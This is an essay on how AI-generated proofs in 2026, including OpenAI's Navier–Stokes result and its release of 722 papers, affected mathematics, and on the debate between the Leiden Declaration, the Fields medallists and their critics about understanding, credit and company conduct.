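No mathematician can decide alone how companies should announce proofs. In 2026 mathematicians published two joint declarations about AI, and thousands of people signed each. Timothy Gowers signed neither, although he agreed with much of both.

### The Leiden Declaration

In September 2025 about 60 people from ten countries met at the Lorentz Center in Leiden to discuss how machines were changing mathematical research. They included mathematicians, computer scientists, philosophers and historians, some with experience in industry or government. A working group of 16 then spent eight months writing the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (Alper, Barany and colleagues, 2026), and other mathematicians commented on an early draft. Everyone in the group had to be happy with the text. Rodrigo Ochigame, a member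 of the group and an anthropologist who studies AI, described "a long, arduous process" to Scientific American.

The group published the declaration on 2 June 2026, 13 days after OpenAI announced the unit distance result. The International Mathematical Union, the field's main worldwide organisation, endorsed it. According to Gizmodo's *A New Declaration Warns AI Could Threaten the Foundations of Mathematics*, more than 130 people had signed it by the time it came out. By July it had over 3,000 signatures.

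The group described what mathematicians value, such as proofs that bring both certainty and understanding, authors who answer for their results, and the freedom to choose their own questions, and explained how AI threatens each. Models can produce false arguments that look like proofs. They often return other people's ideas without crediting them. Companies announce results in press releases or blog posts, sometimes without a paper that anyone could check. Researchers may start to choose questions because AI can handle them rather than because they matter. The group thought that students and early-career mathematicians would often suffer most.

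The longest list of recommendations is for individual mathematicians. They should disclose the tools they use and take full responsibility for the correctness of their papers and citations. They should search for the sources of an AI's ideas, and say so in the paper if they cannot find them. They should also consider whether they could use a smaller or non-commercial tool, or none at all, even if the result takes longer.

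The group wants mathematical societies and funders to keep insisting on peer review, and suggests that they require a human description of the central arguments in any AI proof. It also wants them to support public laboratories independent of industry, and to provide legal help for researchers who work with companies, because individual researchers may be in a weak position when they deal with powerful technology firms (Universiteit Leiden, 2026). The group wants governments to regulate the AI industry, strengthen authors' legal rights and pay for public computing.

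The group asked the least of companies. It said they should meet the standards mathematicians expect of one another when working with mathematicians, and should let employees speak openly about company policy. It acknowledged that mathematicians have a recognised voice in universities and public policy but no comparable role in corporate decisions.

The declaration also covers warfare, mass surveillance and damage to the environment. This breadth makes signing harder for someone who mainly wants better citations. One of its authors, quoted by Gizmodo, does not expect every colleague to agree with every sentence.

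Gowers had attended the Leiden workshop. In his July blog post, he explained that concrete disagreement was not his main reason for not signing. But according to Silicon Reckoner, whose author, Michael Harris, was in the working group, Gowers did object to one recommendation, that credit belongs to humans and "should not be given to automated systems". The group's reason is that AI may hide the human labour behind a result but does not replace it. The unit distance proof gives some support to both sides. The model used methods that number theorists had developed, but none of them had thought to apply those methods to this problem.

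### A rumour about a Millennium problem

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for a solution to each of seven famous problems. By the summer of 2026 mathematicians had solved one. Another of the seven concerned the Navier–Stokes equations, which engineers use to design aircraft and forecasters use to predict the weather. For a fluid that cannot be compressed, the equations are

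```
∂u/∂t + (u · ∇)u = −∇p + νΔu + f        and        ∇ · u = 0
```

Here u is the fluid's velocity at each point, p is the pressure, ν is the viscosity (the internal friction that makes honey flow slowly) and f is any outside force, such as a propeller's push. The first equation is Newton's law that force equals mass times acceleration. The second means no part of the fluid expands or shrinks. Setting ν to zero gives the simpler Euler equations.

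Mathematicians wanted to know whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly can reach infinite speed in a finite time, or "blow up". Quanta Magazine explains in *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* that the answer has no immediate practical use, because a real fluid consists of molecules and cannot blow up. Mathematicians are interested in how strangely a fluid can behave under Newton's law, even if only in theory.

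Infinite speed is easy to arrange if the outside force f can be anything. One can choose a flow that blows up and let f be whatever makes the equation balance. But then f usually blows up too, and the prize problem requires it to stay smooth. Diego Córdoba of the Institute for Mathematical Sciences in Madrid and his former student Luis Martínez-Zoroa found a more promising method. They built an infinite sequence of layers, each a well-behaved solution with a smooth force, and combined them into a solution that blows up. By 2023 they had done this for a version of the Euler equations, but the combined force was still not smooth.

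On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* that an internal system had overcome this difficulty for the Navier–Stokes equations. The system proved that a smooth force can make a fluid at rest reach infinite speed in a finite time, while the fluid's energy stays finite. The fluid forms a vortex that spirals inwards, stretching out and speeding up as it shrinks. The large terms in the equation cancel so precisely that the remaining force is smooth. The system also wrote a formal proof in Lean. The result counts as a solution under the prize rules, although it leaves open whether a fluid can reach infinite speed without any outside force.

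OpenAI had been training a new model since 28 August. On 1 September its researchers heard a rumour that someone had solved two Millennium problems, and they set the model to work on all the open ones. They used groups of agents, which are copies of a model that work independently and send each other messages. For Navier–Stokes, some groups tried to prove that fluids always stay smooth and others tried to prove that they can blow up. After nearly 100 agents had solved the Euler problem with no outside force acting on the fluid, OpenAI moved agents from the other problems to Navier–Stokes. A group of about 10,000 found the proof on 5 September, 88 hours after the first agents had started. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI estimated the computing cost at several million dollars.

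The rumour was wrong. It came from work by Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at OpenAI's competitor Anthropic. They had worked with both companies' models for almost a year, and by 22 August they had a proof, checked in Lean, that solutions of the Euler equations can blow up under a smooth force. They wanted to write a more elegant version, but when they learned that OpenAI knew of their progress and was working on a related problem, they published just before midnight on 7 September. Buckmaster apologised for one of their three papers, which he said "can only be described as AI slop".

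Buckmaster had put all his drafts into Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, quotes Buckmaster as saying that he asked OpenAI whether its model had trained on them and got no answer. OpenAI said that neither its researchers nor its agents had seen the pair's work before it was public, but that it "cannot rule out" that anonymised data from their use of its products had helped to improve its models.

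None of this shows that OpenAI copied anything. Its Euler result covers a different case from Buckmaster and Alpöge's. Its Navier–Stokes proof uses a method similar to theirs, as Howlett reported in *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*, but both teams relied heavily on work Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had already published. Still, OpenAI itself says the rumour was part of the reason it tried. Willison wonders whether just knowing that an unpublished solution exists could now lead someone to spend millions trying to publish one first.

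Charles Fefferman of Princeton, who wrote the official description of the problem, was thrilled and called Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa the heroes of the story. Martínez-Zoroa told Quanta Magazine that he was very happy for Buckmaster, but "it would have been nice to do this ourselves".

### The Fields medallists' argument

Three days after OpenAI's announcement, 25 Fields medallists published a declaration. One of them, Tao (2026), posted it on his blog as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. He wrote that it had grown out of a week of discussions and that the matter was too urgent for the kind of consultation behind the Leiden Declaration. By 16 September more than 7,200 people had signed.

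The medallists objected to companies solving problems as a benchmark and rushing to announce the solutions, though they did not name OpenAI or the Navier–Stokes problem. Stanislav Smirnov, who signed, told the Chinese news magazine 中国新闻周刊 in an interview (*数学在被毁灭*, 2026) that most of his colleagues had not expected things to move so fast or cause such a dispute. He said mathematicians now had to act quickly to set rules for the future.

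But the discontent was older than the announcement. That week a group of mathematicians also launched the Association for Human Mathematics, which they had begun preparing before the news, according to Howlett's *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion*. Tao, who had appeared in a promotional video for OpenAI only a few months earlier, now wrote that the situation had deteriorated markedly.

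The medallists' main argument goes like this:

1. The primary goal of mathematics is conceptual understanding.
2. Solving famous problems was a proxy for that goal, meaning a stand-in that is easier to observe, because a solution was a reliable sign of new insight.
3. AI can now produce solutions without the years of human work that used to bring the insight.
4. Producing answers ever faster could therefore harm mathematics, because nobody would develop the ideas behind them or pass them on.

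Each step is open to challenge, and critics have concentrated on the first and the third.

### Whether mathematics has one aim

Gowers rejects the first step. About 25 years ago, in his essay "The Two Cultures of Mathematics", he described two broad kinds of mathematician: problem-solvers, who try to understand things mainly so that they can solve problems, and theory-builders, who solve problems mainly to understand more. Vukutu's *The cultures of mathematics education* reports Gowers's examples, Paul Erdős for the problem-solvers and Michael Atiyah for the theory-builders.

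Different areas of mathematics suit different people. In a passage that the University of St Andrews reproduces, Gowers contrasts algebraic number theory with graph theory, the study of networks. Algebraic number theorists need to know much of other people's work, because progress often comes from cleverly combining existing results. A newcomer to graph theory can understand its basic object at once. Gowers thought mathematics obviously needed both kinds of mathematician, but that the profession favoured theory-builders.

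The medallists wrote that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. Gowers takes this to mean that theory-builders have the right attitude, and he does not want to tell a large fraction of mathematicians, including himself, that their temperament is wrong. The Leiden group had avoided this difficulty by writing that people do mathematics for many reasons, from curiosity to wanting to solve practical problems.

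Gowers is right that mathematicians want different things, but this doesn't make AI any less of a threat to them. A theory-builder can take an answer from a model and keep trying to understand it, but someone who most enjoys solving problems loses what they wanted, as Noga Alon did when he gave up on Erdős's problems. Gowers agrees that "we are facing a crisis" and only wants to analyze it differently.

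His objection is stronger against the claim that the goals of AI companies and mathematicians are "severely misaligned". OpenAI and many mathematicians both wanted the Navier–Stokes problem solved, though they disagree about who should solve it and how.

The medallists could answer that a field can have a main purpose even if the people in it work for other reasons. Smirnov argues along these lines when he asks why society pays for mathematical research. He thinks mathematics is part of human culture, like music and art, and also a foundation for other sciences and technologies, many of which grew out of work done for its beauty. Problem-solvers have contributed to all this whatever their motives. Gowers suspects that most of the medallists care more about collective understanding than about what any individual wants. If so, they could have made their case without ranking one temperament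 above the other.

Gowers expected people to question his independence. He has contacts in OpenAI's mathematics group and gets its models free, sometimes a few days early, but has never taken money from the company. He adds that language models have overtaken his own research, which gives him more reason to oppose AI than to support it. Gowers describes the attitude of Jacob Tsimerman, another medallist who did not sign, as very similar to his own. A few hours after receiving his medal in July, Tsimerman announced that he was joining OpenAI, according to Coda Story. These connections are relevant, but Gowers published his view of the two temperaments long before OpenAI existed.

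He also worries that mathematicians might become "bitterly divided", and insists that by not signing he was not joining an opposing camp.

### How well the proxy worked

The medallists called the solution of a famous problem "a certain sign of new insights". That is too strong, because the four-colour theorem is an exception. Mathematicians can also gain insight before a problem is solved, as Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa did when they worked out their layers but could not finish the problem.

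But solutions were a fairly good sign of insight, because someone had to think of the key idea and could usually explain it to colleagues. A month before the declaration, Benjamin Collas of Kyoto University described theorems and proofs as the "residue" of mathematical work and human understanding as its product (Collas, 2026). Until recently, it was hard to produce theorems and proofs without at least some understanding.

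With AI, a correct proof can exist before anyone understands it. Buckmaster said that the first AI-generated proof Alpöge sent him was "the most horrendous I have ever read". He and Alpöge knew from Lean that their result was true, but they still had to work on a version that people would want to read. In the past, the first reader of a proof could ask its author to explain it, but here even the people presenting the result were reading a proof they hadn't written.

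People can often catch up, as they did with the unit distance proof. In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), M. Levent Doğan, a postdoc at LMU in Munich, asks why anyone should assume that AI will become extremely good at proving theorems yet remain fundamentally limited. If models learn to explain their proofs as well as they find them, the gap will shrink, though people will still need time to absorb the explanations.

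The mathematician Nestor Guillen thinks that a new and insightful idea from a language model should be a source of "communal pride" for mathematicians (Guillen, 2026, in *Happy, those able to know the causes of things*), though he also considers it very valid to see such news as a nightmare. When Buckmaster gave Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa so much of the credit for the blow-up results, Guillen felt that this supported his case for pride. His view is attractive, but it works only if somebody traces the ideas in these proofs back to the people who had them, which companies have sometimes failed to do.

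### Nguyen's reply

Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician and AI researcher at Google DeepMind, accepts that the true value of mathematics lies in understanding. But in the same post on Proofs and Prompts, he predicts that the medallists' objections "will not age well", because what counts as understanding has always changed. Geometric constructions gave way to algebra, and later came numerical algorithms and computer-assisted proofs. The classification of finite simple groups runs to thousands of pages, more than any one mathematician can fully absorb, and mathematicians routinely cite theorems they have not fully understood. He argues that using a formally checked AI proof in the same way would simply give them more tools. Working out what such a proof means might take "a village of mathematicians", but this could force them to think harder about what is worth understanding.

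He adds that understanding is in some sense a luxury, since a truth can be useful even if nobody knows why it holds. Finding a ship's longitude was once a major scientific challenge that governments offered large rewards for solving. GPS now does it for anyone, and nobody regrets the change. If some celebrated problems turn out to be easy for machines, he would count that as a discovery about the problems.

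Nguyen is right that standards of proof have changed, and mathematicians came to accept the four-colour proof. But they still wanted an explanation, as Thurston would have expected.

The classification of finite simple groups is also less like an AI proof than Nguyen suggests. Nobody understands all of it, but people wrote every part, and a puzzled colleague could ask them about it. Mathematicians can cite a theorem whose proof they haven't worked through because they trust that somebody else has. Lean can replace that person as a guarantee that the theorem is true, but it can't help someone who wants to know whether the same idea would work on a different problem.

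GPS is a good comparison for people who use mathematics as a tool. A sailor wants to know where the ship is and doesn't need to understand satellites. But the Navier–Stokes result has no immediate use, and if nobody understood how the fluid blows up, mathematicians would have learned little more than that it can. Nguyen could reply that such truths are worth having for their own sake, and some mathematicians would agree, though few of them would be content with just a list.

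### Whether answers can do harm

Two friends told Smirnov that mathematicians who complain about AI are like ditch-diggers who complain about excavators. He replied that at an archaeological dig, an excavator is faster but may destroy precious objects that slower workers would have preserved (中国新闻周刊).

His comparison exaggerates the damage, because proving the Navier–Stokes result one way leaves every other route to it open. But AI can take away the reason to look for those routes. The medallists mentioned the problems that supervisors suggest to students. If a model solves one of these first, the student could carry on, but might have nothing to publish.

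The economist Joshua Gans is sceptical of the medallists' complaint (*The Mathematicians are struggling*, 2026). He remembers going to the library for one book and finding a more interesting one beside it. When people began to search online, libraries offered a "look around" feature to preserve that experience, but Gans has never used it. People do give up methods of discovery they once treasured, and often they are right to. But Gans can't know what he would have found on the shelves, so his example doesn't show that nothing was lost.

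So far there is little direct evidence of the harm the medallists fear, partly because it would take years to appear. Buckmaster and Alpöge's experience is a small example of that harm. They had a checked proof and were planning to make it more readable, but the race with OpenAI led them to publish a paper that embarrassed them. Readers got the result sooner, but with a worse explanation. Authors can improve a bad paper later, but they will have less reason to do so once everyone has moved on to the next result.

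In *A beginning for mathematics*, Litt (2026) expects AI to surpass people at most or all of mathematics soon, but he doesn't think the harm is inevitable. He believes human understanding can deepen even as producing new mathematics depends on it less. But he also thinks understanding could plausibly stall if academic mathematics doesn't adapt. In his view, the outcome depends more on what universities and journals do than on how fast the answers arrive.

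Grant Sanderson, who makes popular videos about mathematics, accepts the medallists' argument and asks what could replace proofs as a proxy. In *If math is more than proof*, Sanderson (2026) proposes giving new and compelling explanations the kind of academic credit that proofs of open problems have received. He also thinks this would help outsiders see what mathematicians contribute. If outsiders believe mathematicians exist to produce proofs, a machine that produces proofs will seem to make mathematicians unnecessary.

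### Objections to AI and objections to companies

Some of these complaints are about what the technology does, and others are about how companies behave. If a public university had built OpenAI's model, found the Navier–Stokes proof, cited everyone's work and waited for a journal to review it, the complaints about haste and publicity would disappear. But a student working on the problem would still have lost the chance to solve it first, and no person would have thought of the proof.

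| Objection | Mainly about | Leiden Declaration | Medallists' declaration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models write convincing proofs that are wrong | Technology | Yes | No |
| AI results fail to credit earlier work | Both | Yes | Yes |
| Answers arrive without human understanding | Technology | Briefly | Central |
| Companies train models on papers without consent | Companies | Yes | No |
| Companies announce results too hastily | Companies | Yes | Yes |
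| Companies use mathematics to show off their models | Companies | Yes | Central |
| AI also serves warfare and mass surveillance | Companies and governments | Yes | No |

Most of the medallists' criticism is aimed at companies, but their main argument is about the technology. A solution produced with AI would be a weaker sign of insight even if it came from a considerate university. Companies make the problem worse by racing, which leaves people less time to understand one result before the next arrives. Smirnov can see why companies test their models on mathematics, since the models have become so strong that good tests are hard to find.

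Doğan was "completely dissatisfied" with the declaration. He replied "Well, of course" to the claim that companies and mathematicians have different goals, since companies have commercial objectives. He also thought the medallists had wasted a chance to change what mathematicians themselves reward. This criticism is fair, because the medallists wrote that the issues need urgent attention and that mathematics must adapt, but made no specific demands.

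They also wrote that the outcome will depend largely on the people who control the technology. Mark Braverman of Princeton, who was not writing about the declaration, dislikes discussions that treat mathematicians as spectators. In *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap* (2026), he says they should ask what they want to happen to mathematics, as well as what will happen to it. Companies can choose which famous problems to work on, but they cannot make mathematicians find the answers interesting.

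The Leiden group was much more specific, but it finished writing in May. None of its recommendations covers a company that hears a rumour about someone's unpublished work and puts 10,000 agents on the problem. Most of them concern honesty and fairness, which would not make a proof easier to understand. Its suggestion that societies require a human description of an AI proof's central arguments comes closest to addressing the medallists' concern. If journals adopted it, a published proof would again be a sign that at least one person understood the main ideas, though a company could still post the proof on its own website, as OpenAI did.

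## The October 2026 release of over 700 papers

On 6 October 2026, less than four weeks after the Fields medallists' declaration, OpenAI posted 722 papers written by an internal model to GitHub, a website where programmers share code. The papers covered 372 open problems in almost every broad area of mathematics, from number theory and topology to mathematical physics. AI had solved famous problems before, but mathematicians usually had some time to absorb one solution before the next arrived. In October, some of them found nearly every problem they cared about on the same list.

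### What OpenAI published

OpenAI used about 10,000 agents on the Navier–Stokes problem in September, at a cost of several million dollars. Most of the October results each came from one prompt to one agent, according to *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026). OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says the average result took as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) puts the cost of that computing at very roughly $100 to $1,000.

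OpenAI said the model had fully solved 63% of the 372 problems, or about 234, and settled special cases of another 27%. Only 78 results were counterexamples, which a computer can sometimes find by searching. Most of the others were general proofs.

The model failed far more often than it succeeded. OpenAI had given it about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model*, so it made progress on about 9% and fully solved about 6%. Henry Wilton, who studies infinite groups, complained in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) that OpenAI had not shared its failure rates or explained how it selected the problems. He seems to have missed the overall count, but a specialist can't learn from it which kinds of problem the model fails to solve. OpenAI released the prompts and a summary of the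 model's reasoning for only ten results.

Wilton also objected that the papers had no named human authors, which he took to imply that mathematics is no longer a human activity. OpenAI had defended this practice in August, during the dispute over its ten results.

According to Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026), Lean had checked the main results of 300 of the 719 papers that remained after OpenAI withdrew three, or about 42%. The share of problems with a formal proof may differ, because some problems have several papers. On 10 October, Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

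OpenAI withdrew three of the papers within a day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a sign error ruined an argument in one paper and a construction that two others depended on. By 10 October OpenAI had repaired another 14, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research at this level. Few errors had been found, but nobody could have read more than a fraction of the papers in four days.

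A mistake in one paper can also spread to papers that build on it. One of the best-known results concerns Hilbert's tenth problem for fractions, which asks whether an algorithm can decide if any given polynomial equation has a solution in fractions. Mathematicians have known since 1970 that no such algorithm exists for whole-number solutions. For example, the equation y² = x³ − 2 has the whole-number solution x = 3, y = 5, because 25 = 27 − 2. It also has the solution x = 129/100, y = 383/1000, which is much harder to spot. The model's 62-page paper concludes that no algorithm exists for fractions either, but the argument relies on two other papers in the release, and Leech and colleagues listed both as unconfirmed.

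OpenAI had consulted an advisory group on mathematics and AI at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. OpenAI calls the group independent, though TechSpot reports that the company had recently helped assemble it. OpenAI said it had followed the group's recommendations on publishing. But it rejected a more important request, that developers stop testing advanced problems on proprietary models, saying it needed such tests to develop tools for mathematics and other sciences. It also promised better citations and explanations in future releases, and money for workshops and conferences on understanding AI results.

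### A result about prime numbers

The result that astonished people most was a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, which limits how irregularly the primes can be spread out. Near a large number t, about one whole number in ln t is prime, where ln is the natural logarithm, so adding up 1/ln t from 2 to x gives an estimate of the number of primes below x. For x = 1,000,000, the estimate is about 78,627, and the true number is 78,498.

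How far off this prediction can be depends on the Riemann zeta function. When s is greater than 1, the function is

```
ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s + …
```

Mathematicians extend it to complex numbers, which have a real and an imaginary part. The zeros that matter here are the inputs with real part β between 0 and 1 where the extended function equals 0. Each zero contributes an error of roughly x^β to the prediction, so a larger β means a larger error. For every zero with real part β, there is another with real part 1 − β. The Riemann hypothesis is that β is always 1/2, which would make the errors as small as possible.

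Before October, mathematicians could exclude zeros only from a thin region at the edge of this range. That region narrows as the imaginary part grows, so they could not rule out zeros with β arbitrarily close to 1. The model proved that β is never greater than 7/8. By symmetry, it is never less than 1/8, so a quarter of the range contains no zeros. The error in the prediction is then at most about x^(7/8), ignoring smaller factors. For x = 10²⁴ that is 10²¹, compared with 10¹² under the full Riemann hypothesis.

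The paper is 199 pages long and proves the same for Dirichlet L-functions, relatives of the zeta function that describe primes in sequences such as 1, 5, 9, 13. Leech and colleagues report that the formal statement takes nine lines and uses Mathlib's definition of the zeta function, which leaves little room for a mismatch. Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University wrote that if a person had done it, it would be "an instant Fields Medal, no questions asked". The proof of the Riemann hypothesis superseded it six weeks later.

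### What mathematicians wrote two days later

On 8 October the editors of Proofs and Prompts posted a collection of short reactions and invited more. Contributors signed their names but did not give a university or career stage, because the editors wanted to show that everyone was in this together. Contributors chose whether to write, and indifferent people had little reason to. The collection is therefore good evidence of what some mathematicians felt they had lost, but not of how many felt it or whether younger ones felt it more. A New York Times report, republished as The Straits Times' *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’* (2026), also described mathematicians as split between excitement and alarm.

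Xiaolei Wu woke up on the last day of a national holiday in China to many messages containing the same PDF, which listed solutions to almost all the major open problems in Wu's field, group theory. Wu had tried many times to solve one of them with ChatGPT, and had expected AI to need about another year to get this far. Some people on social media were still claiming that the problems solved in their own fields were not so important, but Wu wrote, "I guess I had already passed that stage."

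The announcement claimed proofs of every major open problem that Hugo Duminil-Copin had ever publicly mentioned, whether in a talk, an article or a grant proposal. Duminil-Copin is a Fields medallist who works on percolation, the study of how random connections join into large clusters. He had expected to see a few of these problems there, but "Not all at once. Not with such nonchalance" (quoted in Calegari, 2026, *Mathematics has changed. Let’s act like it*).

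He had not solved these problems, so he was not complaining that OpenAI had taken credit for his theorems. But students learn what is worth attempting from the problems that a senior mathematician mentions in public over many years. He also relies heavily on those problems to explain, to other people and perhaps to himself, what his work is for.

Nicholas Williams welcomed the new facts and said that mathematicians also have to think about what the good conjectures should be. But it felt to him like "the end of an era" in which mathematicians stood out because they could solve problems, and he found this sad for people who like solving them.

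This ability had become a distinguishing feature partly because it is easy to recognise. Windows on Theory points out that solving an open problem is the easiest way to verify that someone has done something both new and interesting. Bessis, for example, set aside his most innovative preprint to finish a more tedious one, which used one of his new definitions to prove a well-known conjecture. The proof permanently raised his status, although he thinks the definitions were the better mathematics and calls the David who solved the conjecture a "social parasite" of the David who wrote them.

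If Bessis is right, mathematicians had tied their professional identity to the wrong skill. Collas and Gualtieri had argued something similar in August, after OpenAI's ten results. *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI* (Collas, 2026) called the anxiety legitimate but "attached to the wrong loss", because machines were not producing understanding. *Mathematics and the LLM* (Gualtieri, 2026) took the panic as a sign of a deeper identity crisis. Gualtieri wrote that no serious mathematician thinks the subject is just mechanically deriving consequences from axioms, and urged students to reject the idea that a new tool threatens it.

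This is a persuasive account of what mathematics is for, but people who spent 20 years learning to solve hard problems knew what they enjoyed and what they were good at. Baker describes the difficulty more sympathetically. He says that developing powerful theories used to be inseparable from thinking like a mathematician and training students, so the profession could use some of its goals as proxies for others without working out which it valued most.

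In response, Williams named something that mathematicians still do besides solving problems, while Roman Sauer warned against narrowing the job to whatever currently looks human, which he thought would force people into "a diminishing role". Sauer had a personal reason to be wary, because two papers connected to his favourite trick turned up in the model's solutions to two problems that, he wrote, "could not be farther apart". The trick replaces a geometric space with a more flexible object from ergodic theory, the study of how systems behave over long periods. Sauer used it in the first paper, written with Sabine Braun, and in the second paper, Hannah Alpert extended their work.

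Many people would have said that only a good mathematician could apply an old trick in an unexpected place. Sauer concluded that mathematicians must "radically expand" their view of what a mathematician is and does. He did not say what to add, but it would be unfair to expect that two days after the release. His warning also applies to Williams's example, since a model may learn to pose good conjectures too.

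Henry Bradford worried most about people who have not yet become mathematicians. It takes years of effort before one can contribute anything, and he feared that bright young people might no longer have enough incentive to put them in. He still hoped that AI could enrich people's understanding, but thought this would require mathematicians to agree on a realistic way for young scholars to become established.

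### Whose problems were they?

Wilton made the angriest of these arguments. In his view, open problems are "a resource that the mathematical community developed" over decades or centuries, and mathematicians gave them their value. They provide structure, long-term goals and a way to measure progress. The release included solutions to more than a dozen problems he cares about a lot. He wrote that a release like this would suit a company that set out to destroy the mathematical community.

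If problems are a resource, solving one uses it up only in part. The theorem remains available to everyone, and its proof usually raises new questions. But a problem that has defeated experts for 30 years also gives mathematicians a way to judge partial results. If a young mathematician proves a special case, everyone in the field can see roughly how much that is worth. Once the whole problem is solved, the special case may be worth very little.

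Mathematicians publish their problems so that other people will solve them, and nobody accuses a colleague who solves one of depleting a shared resource. But a person usually solves one or two major problems and then spends years explaining the method and suggesting what to try next, which gives the field time to agree on new goals. OpenAI posted hundreds of results on the same day and left most of the explaining to others.

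About nine in ten of the problems OpenAI tried remain open because the model could not make progress on them, but a doctoral student choosing among them cannot know whether the next model will. Mathematicians can also pose new problems, but a problem takes a long time to gain the standing Wilton describes, because that standing comes largely from good mathematicians trying and failing to solve it. If AI solves most new problems within a few months of their being posed, few will ever gain that standing.

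Wilton also argued that mathematicians could not digest the results because OpenAI had not submitted its papers to journals. This was too pessimistic, at least for the most famous ones. The release included a separate proof that Landau–Siegel zeros do not exist. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* describes these as possible zeros of certain L-functions with no imaginary part and a real part very close to 1. Within a month, mathematicians were competing to write the simplest proof. Ben Green of Oxford produced an elegant one through conversations with OpenAI's Astra, and Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, got it down to three pages.

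Bryce Kerr of the University of New South Wales, who wrote another version, generally does not read AI papers directly. He asks an AI to explain the main ideas, tries to fill in the details himself and asks more questions when he gets stuck. He compares this to asking a colleague about a paper. So people can understand a proof that has no human author, if enough of them want to. But most of the 372 problems are much less famous than this one.

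### Two fields that lost their main problems

Mathematicians have seen the central questions of a whole subject settled before, but never in so many subjects on one day. Calegari, a number theorist at the University of Chicago, cited the classification of finite simple groups as a precedent. It sorts the building blocks of symmetry into several infinite families and 26 exceptions.

In 1972 Daniel Gorenstein announced a programme for working out the full list of finite simple groups. He declared the classification complete in 1983, but one case, the quasithin groups, was unfinished. Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith needed another two decades to complete it. Meanwhile, Gorenstein, Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon began a revised proof because the original was scattered over thousands of pages written by many people.

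Calegari calls the classification a huge success that was also a failure, because it reduced interest in the subject. Once the famous problem was solved, most mathematicians turned to other things, leaving good questions unanswered. John Conway's favourite was why the Monster exists at all, which the classification does not explain. Calegari offers this as an outsider's impression and has no figures on how many people left. But he is trying to cheer mathematicians up, so he has little reason to exaggerate the loss of interest.

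William Thurston gave a first-hand account of the same thing in his 1994 essay. His first subject was foliations, which are ways of dividing a space into layers that fit together smoothly, like the pages of a book. The surface of a doughnut divides easily into circles this way. On a sphere, circles of latitude shrink to points at the poles, and every other arrangement of curves also fails somewhere. In the 1970s Thurston worked out when foliations exist on much more general spaces, and he proved big theorems faster than he could write them up.

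Within a couple of years, people began to leave the field. Mathematicians advised students not to go into foliations because Thurston was cleaning the subject out. Some told him, as a compliment, that he was killing the field. Thurston thought that it still had interesting questions and that neighbouring subjects would have advanced faster if people had stayed. He also thought that by 1994 few mathematicians understood what the experts of the 1970s had known.

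Thurston blamed two things. His papers assumed background and insights that newcomers lacked, so the main proofs were very hard to learn. There was also too little left for anyone else to do. He had supposed that people wanted answers, but they mainly wanted to understand the subject for themselves, and they needed credit for theorems to have careers.

When Thurston moved on to three-dimensional spaces, he instead put much of his effort into lectures, notes and shared background, and left many results for others to prove. The subject flourished, though this was also the work that Jaffe and Quinn criticised. Calegari studied at the University of Melbourne among Thurston's former students and other topologists. He says that what he absorbed there about three-dimensional spaces has helped his career "immeasurably", even though he works in number theory.

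In Calegari's account, people left group theory because its main problem had been solved. In Thurston's, people left a subject because they couldn't understand the answers and had nothing to gain from staying. Thurston's account is more useful here because he later changed his methods and saw a different result, though one man's work in two subjects is weak evidence. His experience suggests that whoever publishes the answers can reduce the damage. By his standards, OpenAI made a poor start, because it published many results in papers that even sympathetic readers found hard to follow and left the workshops for later.

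AI can now explain a difficult paper to someone like Kerr, which should reduce the first of Thurston's two problems but does nothing about the second. People who left foliations or finite groups could also move to another part of mathematics where their training was still useful and the problems were still open. Someone who left percolation in October 2026 would have found the same model being used in most other fields.

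### Calegari's case against sadness

Calegari published his essay on Tao's blog on 1 November, and called its first part "Why we should not be sad". He says the papers contain tremendous ideas, but concedes to critics that they are "atrociously written", violate the community's expectations about attribution and are sometimes wrong. But mathematicians have little control over companies worth trillions of dollars, so he would rather they focus on whom they hire, what they publish and how they train students, which they control much more.

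Calegari then challenges the feeling that AI is hollowing out the subject. His own field includes the Langlands program, a vast set of conjectures connecting number theory with other parts of mathematics. The October release made "barely a dent" in the program's general problems. He argues that even if it had solved them all, it would be naive to conclude that number theory was finished, just as the periodic table did not finish chemistry. The problems mathematicians call central to a field are only the most natural boundaries of what they understand so far, and solving one gives them somewhere new to explore.

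Calegari's example is a number he has wondered about since he was 15:

```
ζ(3) = 1 + 1/2³ + 1/3³ + 1/4³ + …
```

Euler had found that the corresponding sum with squares equals π²/6, but he found no such formula for cubes. As a boy, Calegari dreamed of finding one. Later he learned of deep conjectures that would explain what kind of number ζ(3) is. The obvious question, whether ζ(3) is a fraction, turned out to capture only a little of the more interesting problem. Roger Apéry proved in the 1970s that it is not a fraction, but an answer that looks final can leave most of the interesting mathematics still to do. His proof has inspired Calegari for more than 30 years because it hints at a still unexplained connection between certain functions and the arithmetic of whole numbers.

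Calegari also thinks AI could help mathematicians work more broadly. At present, they tend to get stuck at the first natural conjecture they cannot prove. It has distressed him how often mathematicians at all levels cannot explain why their work is interesting, even to someone slightly outside their field. He thinks the profession has rewarded narrow technical skill over a larger vision. AI might also make it easier for one person to become an expert in two deep subjects and pursue a crazy idea that combines them, which is hard to do now.

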